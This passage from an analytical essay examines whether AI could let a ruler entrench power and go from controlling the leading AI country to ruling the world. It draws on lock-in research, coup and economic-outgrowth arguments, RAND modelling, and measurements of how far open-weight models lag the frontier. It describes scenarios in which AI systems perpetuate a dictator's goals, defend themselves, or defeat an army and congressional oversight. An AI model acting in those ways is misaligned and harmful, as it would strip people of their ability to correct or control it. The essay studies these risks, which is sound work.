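This matters only to a ruler who wants the regime to last beyond a normal lifetime. Stalin and Mao both held power until they died. Caplan expected technology to help regimes last longer eventually. A regime might use brain scans to keep secret sceptics out of the party, select children for obedience, or extend the leader's life. He thought better surveillance of the public would add little, because totalitarian regimes were already very stable as long as their leaders stayed committed. William MacAskill, whose paper is summarised in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*,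 includes "the first immortal beings" among developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though without much confidence.

Another solution is to hand the state over to an AI system. 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator who gives an AI system full control of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity, with instructions to keep pursuing the dictator's goals after the dictator dies. The dictator could have the system make many copies of itself, use error-correcting software, and move to new hardware when the old wore out.

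The most detailed study of this idea is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. Computers can store information almost perfectly, because many sites can hold copies of a file, compare them regularly and repair any errors before they spread. A ruler could store a detailed record of their values this way, and perhaps even a working simulation of their brain. AI systems would then interpret the record and act on it. If one of them began to drift from its original aims, others could compare it with the stored version and reset it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

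That conclusion depends on the study's assumption that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself against external threats. The argument is therefore about how to keep an already dominant institution from changing its aims. It gives no reason to think that an AI successor in one country could survive an attack by a stronger neighbour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly claims that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time, provided there is no "competition from other states".

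Rivals would also make it harder to preserve the ruler's aims. Caplan's world government could avoid all change, but an AI successor with capable neighbours would have to adopt new weapons, new hardware and eventually better versions of itself. With each major upgrade, its aims could shift or someone could tamper with them. If it refused to upgrade, it would keep its aims but might lose the country. This is a milder form of Caplan's dilemma, because a machine can probably check a new version of itself much more thoroughly than Mao could check Deng.

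### Estimates of the risk

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will both emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he acknowledged that the figure involved guesswork. He also said how the estimate would change under certain conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
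| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall during the thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries makes by far the biggest difference to Caplan's estimates. The risk is 250 times higher if one country remains than if the number doesn't fall. His figures are hard to reconcile with his view that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If a fall to one country would bring a 25% risk and the total risk is 5%, the chance of that fall can't be more than one in five. Somin offers a vaguer guess that, even if a world government came into being, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far less than 50%.

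80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. It multiplies three rough guesses:

- a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible for a ruler to become entrenched;
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use the technology for this;
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

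The result is about 0.3%, or roughly 1 in 330. Caplan's 5% estimate covers a thousand years, which is ten times as long, so it comes to about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two estimates are for different events, and Caplan expected world government to emerge gradually over centuries.

The 80,000 Hours figure is also very unstable. In a response when the article came out, Althaus quoted it as giving a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely. 80,000 Hours updated the article after receiving feedback, and the present figure is about 90 times higher. Althaus thought the chance that such a regime, or a fanatical one, would permanently control a significant *part* of the future might be more than 1%.

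None of these numbers is an estimate of the chance that one person could rule one country for a few decades. Caplan's is about a world government. The last step of the 80,000 Hours calculation combines beating foreign rivals with becoming entrenched at home, although the article also describes a regime that becomes entrenched in one country without getting the technology first. Someone who thinks national control is enough could accept both estimates and still consider one-person rule in a single country quite likely.

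Caplan's estimates also depend on how he expected a world government to arise. He thought it would begin democratically or not at all, perhaps through the gradual merger of unions like the European Union. Bostrom had suggested that a country could instead make a breakthrough in something like nanotechnology or AI and use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the first country could keep its monopoly for long enough. If it could, its ruler might be able to get rid of the freer countries before they became a threat.

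## The view that ruling the leading AI country leads to ruling the world

Unlike Caplan, several writers on advanced AI think the leading country might stay ahead long enough to dominate the rest. If they are right, whoever took over that country could use a national monopoly on AI to gain a worldwide one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write in the Forethought report on coups that very rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others. Leaders of a coup in the leading country, currently the United States and possibly China in future, could then "effectively seize control over the rest of the world". A footnote lists four ways this could happen. The leading country might stop others from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that change the balance of power at least as much as nuclear weapons did, keep its economy growing faster than everyone else's, or take control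 of solar energy in space.

In a post announcing the Forethought report, Davidson added that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to stage a coup in the leading country first. The claim doesn't apply to a ruler whose country is far behind, and it may not apply to one whose country is only just ahead. A commenter on the post argued that AI capable of a coup would probably soon be strong enough to end the international race too, but conceded that this doesn't hold if the race is very close.

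The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further, arguing that the likely result is a global dictatorship in all but name, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state first builds artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its main example is an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, who runs the project that builds the first superintelligence and decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats it, and if Congress demands control of the system, the agency refuses.

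The opponents in this example are all American. The essay goes from defeating them to ruling the world without describing what any foreign government does, because it assumes that superintelligence could beat any military. It allows that this outcome might be avoided if the AI refuses orders that violate people's liberties, or if progress is slow, control of AI is widely spread, and no new generation is strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. A commenter objected that dozens of serious developers in rival countries are competing, which makes a messy multipolar world more likely than a monopoly.

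### Growth that speeds up

Whether a country could take over the world by force depends on how large an AI lead it would need to overpower other states. Davidson looked for a peaceful route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that produced nearly everything would have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone. Davidson describes the article as speculative and deliberately leaves out the possibility of other countries using force to stop the leader.

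In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grew at the same rate, it would still be about eight times as large in a century.

AI that could do all mental and physical work might change this. A country can't quickly turn extra output into more human workers, but it could use that output to build robots and computers. These would produce more output, which would pay for more of them. Davidson expects this loop to make growth "superexponential", meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth so much.

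His model uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

In this equation, Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The country's growth rate is always k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows how two countries with starting outputs of 30 and 20 grow if k is 0.001.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio | Larger country's growth rate | Smaller country's growth rate |
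|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 3% | 2% |
| 25 | 120 | 40 | 3 | 12% | 4% |
| 32 | 750 | 56 | 13.5 | 75% | 5.6% |

The ratio takes 25 years to double and then more than quadruples in the next seven. The equation predicts infinite output for the larger country a few months into year 34, so it must become inaccurate before then.

A more realistic version would cap the growth rate. The larger country would reach the cap about 17 years before the smaller one, and the ratio of their outputs would keep rising during those years. With a cap of 12% a year, the ratio would settle at about 7.4. For the larger country to end up with 99% of their combined output, the cap would have to be about 28% a year, at which an economy doubles every two and a half years. Davidson similarly says that output would have to double every couple of years, and he thinks it could eventually double in weeks.

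### Half of the world's output

The example assumes each country grows alone. Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so Davidson expects large trading blocs, rather than large countries, to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with one another, they would together have three quarters of world output and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

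Davidson finds it plausible that the leading AI country would come to rule the world. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Presumably he applied the increase to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, since eight times America's 25% share would exceed 100%. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

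The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) gives a more cautious account of how AI could widen the gaps between countries. Its title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and it considers whether AI will cause a second divergence. The Council finds the United States ahead on most measures of investment, performance and use, with China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, although China's government also spends heavily. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of generative AI use that year, partly because they lack electricity. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) describes the paper's main subject as the divide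 between countries that can afford to invest in AI and those that may fall behind.

The Council's figures show that ordinary forecasts are far from Davidson's threshold. The paper largely sets aside AI that could do everything people can and collects estimates for more limited AI, mostly over about ten years. The estimated gains in output range from about 1% to 45%. Even if AI made the US economy 45% larger and did nothing for any other country, the American share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%.

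A country could reach the threshold if AI can replace human workers completely. For this scenario, the Council cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth rises to 45% a year. If the United States grew that fast while everyone else grew at 3%, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years. The sequence argument therefore depends on AI being much more powerful than most economic forecasts assume, and transforming one country well before the others.

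### Depending on foreign suppliers

A growing economy needs many different goods, including roads, robots, solar panels and chips, and no country makes everything it needs. The equation leaves this out because it counts all output as interchangeable. Advanced chips are the clearest case. The United States can't produce them without machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and if it cut itself off it would have to rediscover what ASML knows.

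Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but doubts that it would stop a determined leader. Suppose the United States already had more than half of world output and suddenly ended all foreign trade. Even if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the American share would still be above half, and the United States would still be on course to outgrow the rest. The threat alone might persuade other countries to accept a trade deal that kept the United States on that course. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, replacing one foreign supplier after another, so that its output never fell.

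Governments rarely accept a deep recession for a distant advantage, but an economy that was doubling every year or even every week would soon make up the loss. Davidson thinks a few weeks of slower growth might seem worth accepting for dominance over rival nations. A dictator could find this even easier to accept, because no voters could punish them for the recession. This supports the sequence argument only if growth has already become extremely fast. At today's growth rates, an economy that lost two thirds of its output would take decades to recover.

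### Stopping other countries from copying

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Economists call this spread of technology diffusion, and it is the main reason Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the past century. The leader has to make each discovery, which is slow and expensive, while followers can adopt the result.

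AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power while answering. Davidson believes the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. A country that wanted to outgrow the world would have to slow its followers down a great deal.

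Ordinary business would make it harder for the leading AI country to rule the world. Suppose American companies had the best AI. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would still be in other countries, so the companies could earn huge sums by selling their AI's help abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI shows workers in Germany how to use their existing factories to build advanced robots. The robots are then in Germany, where they build the next generation. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue, and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

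The United States currently restricts exports of AI chips to China, and Davidson regards these restrictions as an early form of what a bloc of allies might do to outgrow authoritarian countries. But the Council of Economic Advisers describes the Trump administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports may make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those countries products to study and machines to build with.

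Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would currently make that effort. American companies compete for foreign customers, and many Americans would object to seeking dominance by excluding other democracies from trade, which would make everyone poorer, including Americans.

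A group that had staged a coup could ignore these objections. Davidson points out in the Forethought article that such a group might want power for its own sake, and so might try to outgrow the rest of the world. It could also have obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy. It would then not need other people's cooperation, and could block any sale that helped foreigners catch up. This is the most specific reason anyone has given for thinking that rule over one country would lead to rule over the world.

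A coup could also make it harder to go on to rule the world, which Davidson doesn't discuss. The United States has more than half of world output only together with its allies, and they might not stay in a trading bloc run by someone who had just overthrown American democracy. The ruler would then need the United States to pass half of world output alone, perhaps without ASML's machines. If the country already produced 70% of world output at the time of the coup, the ruler could lose every ally and still have more than half, but at 30% losing them would leave the ruler short.

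### Setting a precedent

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might later split in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51, since most of them would eventually be left behind too.

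Davidson thinks the members might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that no smaller group within the bloc could use to justify a split, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. His point about governments applies most strongly to one-person rule, because a ruler whose machines ran the whole economy would have no partners who could leave.

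### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If technology made it possible to collect the rest, a country that controlled the solar system could have vastly more energy than all the others combined. Davidson suggests that a country might use a temporary lead to claim these resources.

He doesn't assume that the leader would get all of them. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system, especially if other countries realised what they stood to lose. In that case the race into space would leave relative power unchanged. But the leader might claim more than its share if arriving first gave it a large advantage, or if it convinced others that it would respect their independence.

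Even dividing the solar system in proportion to each country's output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has reached 90% of world output through better technology. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reaches them, other countries can catch up. But if the leader has already taken 90% of the solar system by then, the others can match its technology but not its resources, so its ruler would no longer have to fear falling behind.

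### One company instead of a country

Davidson also considers whether a company could outgrow the world by itself. He thinks this is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The head of such a company might gain power over every country without taking over a government.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its own research, then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable laws or sabotaging competitors. The monopoly would give it nearly all the high-quality mental work in the world. It would also need factories, machines and robots, and the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. No company could buy more than a small fraction of that, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

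Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine more months before a competitor catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the capital doubled every two months, it would reach only about $23 trillion. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AI first matches people at everything, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion.

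He later added a note saying that the company's chances were better than he had thought. He decided that the relevant moment comes after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research make AI progress faster and faster. By then, AI would be far better than humans at designing machines, and capital might double much sooner.

A company would leak less technology than a country, because its managers can decide together what to sell and to whom. But the company operates on some government's territory, and Davidson notes that the government would have strong national security reasons to step in. The company would have to hold it off for months while building an industrial base that could also make weapons. Seizing the government first would remove that obstacle, which is another reason to expect a would-be world ruler to begin with one country.

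### A six-month head start

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help followers. Replying to the article, he argued that even a small country might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked it or imposed an effective blockade. He thought a head start of years would definitely be enough, and that months might be.

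Kokotajlo's main argument is that other countries could not copy the leading country's technology fast enough. Spies, engineers and companies copy technology at a human pace. If AI made one country's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart its products and work out how to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. He also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would do the secret work, leaving few people to bribe or recruit.

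Davidson agreed that spying would become harder, but he thought followers mostly learn from products on sale and published results. He also saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies has the finished product as a guide. They turned out to have different situations in mind. Davidson was imagining followers with good AI of their own or access to the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining that one country had superintelligence and the others would not have it for months.

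On that assumption, Davidson conceded much of the argument. He estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. Germany might then be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI to copy American products.

Kokotajlo also argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the world with a six-month lead. In his example, Israel got superintelligence six months before the United States, earned enormous sums from software and inventions, and spent the money on minerals and robot factories. He acknowledged that this starting point was unlikely. If the United States had far more computing power, as it does now, it would probably catch up quickly.

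Davidson's remaining doubts were about how long industrial growth would take and who would get the profits. Once the intelligence explosion levelled off, followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new robot economy took many more years, they would still have time to catch up. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could demand a large share of the profits in return for their help, or wait six months and work with the follower. Governments could tax whatever the leader built on their territory. He also saw no reason for Israel as a whole to pull ahead unless its government worked closely with the AI company. Otherwise, the company would trade with whoever offered the best terms, mostly foreign firms.

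They came closer to agreement on the odds. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. They disagree mostly about how soon machines could build more machines, which nobody has been able to measure. If machines could do this within weeks, a ruler who took over the leading country might need to hold it for only a few months before outgrowing everyone else, but if it would take years, foreign governments would have time to respond.

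### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when an early lead in AI fades and when it grows. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps growing on its own, so that nothing the follower can do restores the balance in time to matter.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have to run it. If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, the equations are:

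Yearly change in the quality gap = a × (quality gap) + b × (use gap)

Yearly change in the use gap = c × (quality gap) + d × (use gap)

The letters replace Sytsma's Greek symbols. *a* and *d* are negative if the gaps tend to close by themselves, for example because the follower copies the leader. *b* measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, and *c* measures how much improvements in that AI increase its use. The lead fades only if *a* + *d* is negative and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*.

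Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 20% a year if left alone, so that *a* × *d* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows without limit, even though the follower copies just as fast. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

He describes two other ways for a lead to grow. In an intelligence explosion, *a* is positive because better AI speeds up further improvements to AI. The leader can also spend its extra income on data centres, which let it run more AI and earn still more. A shortage of hardware can make the lead permanent if the follower can't afford to expand as quickly.

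Davidson thinks the leader has to block diffusion deliberately, which is why a coup matters so much in his argument. In Sytsma's model, however, diffusion only has to be slower than the processes that widen the gap, so a democracy could gain a decisive economic advantage without trying to. Someone who later seized power there would inherit that advantage.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated 20 years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and randomly chosen values for the uncertain numbers. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start. The leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining runs, the gap was still growing after 20 years, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

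A hundredfold gap in output per person would easily meet Davidson's threshold. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and if each American produced 100 times as much as a person elsewhere, the country would account for about 80% of world output.

These percentages depend on the values that Sytsma allowed, so they are not real-world odds. He drew *a* evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have assumed an intelligence explosion. Of these, 1,942 (nearly four in five) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about one in 18). For someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, the model is evidence that extreme dominance is possible but uncommon.

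Sytsma also tested whether the follower could recover by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. When the follower took strong measures after the leader had become five times richer, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Weaker measures taken earlier generally worked better than stronger ones taken later. The model doesn't cover how a follower would impose such restrictions, and some followers would have nothing the leader needed.

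The model leaves out trade and alliances, and it covers income rather than military power. Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader could force other countries to obey. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, although some runs reached it in three. Someone who seized the leading country near the start of that period would have to hold it for years with only a national monopoly, while other states could foresee the gap and try to prevent it.

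## How long a lead in AI lasts

Someone who seized the leading AI country would have to use its lead before other countries caught up, or stop them from catching up. A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. Published estimates for the closest followers range from about two to ten months, mostly because they come from different tests.

A capability gap, unlike a lead measured in time, is the difference between what the leader and the follower can do at the same moment. A follower six months behind could have slightly worse or hopelessly inferior AI, depending on how much the leader improves in that time.

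### Measuring the distance

Most estimates compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so these estimates also give a rough idea of how far China trails the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open-weight model became available to download with the date a closed model that scored at least as well first became publicly available. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Among older models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind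 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

The lag is shortest when measured on the day an open-weight model is released. It then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December, the same Kimi model was 93 days behind.

A second index shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's model 55 points on a set of ten tests. When the model launched in October, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and three other leading American models scored 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

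Using a score that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* page lists an average of three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives an average since 2023. The longer figure is compatible with the shorter ones because the best open-weight models in the earlier years included Meta's Llama models, which are American.

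The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), also arrived at a longer lag when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model has a capability θ and each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model gets the question right is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, and CAISI thinks the best Chinese models generally trail by about that much. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's. The tests in DeepSeek's own report implied a lag of only two months.

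Governments can use hacking as a weapon, so the lead in hacking matters separately from the overall lead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it matched closed models that were four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind at hacking, and about six months behind overall.

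Whether a model appears to lead or trail can depend on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. The assessment also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

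Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that by September Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was good at building complete cyberattacks on its own. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could do this. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and wants tighter restrictions on Chinese AI companies. But the five-month gap is close to an outside estimate. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

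### Why the numbers can mislead

Once most models get nearly everything on a test right, the test can no longer distinguish between them. CAISI's results for three models show this.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
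| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek was far behind on the two tests that CAISI or others kept private, though its mathematics results alone would suggest it had caught up. Companies can tune a model to public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and estimates a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

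Whether the lag appears to be growing or shrinking also depends on the tests. The same post finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has been longer since. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Any fixed set of tests is bound to favour some period, so SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each. Even then, there may be no test yet for a new ability when a leading model first gains it. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, so open-weight models are always catching up.

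Companies also don't release everything they have. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. A ruler who controlled such a laboratory could use its unreleased models, which could be months ahead of anything on sale. Chinese companies have private models too. Anthropic believes they are starting to keep their best work closed, and if so, the lag in open-weight models will overstate how far behind China is.

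Some of the lag is deliberate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before it released the weights. A government that wanted the hacking skills could ask Moonshot for a version trained on that material.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a ruler needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two periods are the same if followers keep up their pace, but they can be very different if the leader's latest step was unusually hard or if somebody cuts off the follower's supply of chips. AISI makes this point about its own results, which don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

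### How followers catch up

DeepSeek-R1 shows how several ways of catching up can work together. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, 130 days later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

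DeepSeek then published R1's weights, which saved other developers much of the work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, people in the field say that other Chinese laboratories keep up by taking DeepSeek's strong, free base model and training it further.

**Publication** is the easiest route for a ruler to close at home, because the ruler can forbid researchers to publish and companies to release weights. But rivals can still learn from seeing what a new system does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares a breakthrough to the first four-minute mile, which showed other runners that it was possible. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. A ruler who used a new capability openly, say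 in a war, would show every rival what to work on.

Training a model on a rival's answers, called **distillation**, doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

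Distillation has limits, especially for small models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a company use several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. A ruler who didn't need the revenue could prevent distillation completely by not selling access to the model.

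**Staff** spread ideas when they change jobs and when they gossip. For example, researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But people also move towards the leader, since the richest companies pay best. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A dictator could forbid researchers to leave. The best foreign researchers might then stop coming, but this would matter less once AI did most of the research.

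**Theft of weights** would be faster than any of these. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copied them would have the model itself. A ruler can reduce the risk by tightening security at data centres and giving fewer people access, but can't rule it out, especially if a foreign government has AI that is good at hacking. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, and might not know how to build its successor.

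Chips matter most at present. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that clever methods can make up for such a difference. Even a follower that learned every secret of a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) lists several ways Chinese companies have got round American restrictions on chip exports. US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which they can do because US law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. A sole ruler of the United States could close that loophole immediately, but would depend on Dutch and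 Taiwanese companies for much of the other restrictions' effect. A sole ruler of almost any other country would have no comparable power to restrict access to chips.

Secrecy cannot prevent **independent discovery**. If foreign scientists have talent, chips and time, they will eventually find what the leader found. Epoch AI expects companies with little computing power to make discoveries more slowly than the richest ones, because most of the computing in AI research goes into experiments. A ruler could therefore delay discovery by keeping chips scarce abroad. To stop it, the ruler would have to control or destroy every capable foreign laboratory, which would require something close to a worldwide monopoly.

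A ruler whose country isn't in the lead benefits from every open route to catching up. By downloading models that others publish, a dictator in a middling country can stay within several months of the frontier for the cost of the computers. Running the models can be inexpensive too. AISI paid about $85 for one long hacking run with Claude Opus 4.5, and estimates that a run with GLM-5.2, which got equally far, costs $46. The dictator's opponents also benefit, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer took up to a year to match the frontier.

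### Can policy make the lead longer?

In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argued that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies by 2028. It estimated that the United States was then at least several months ahead. In the paper's hopeful scenario, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for what American laboratories release in 2028.

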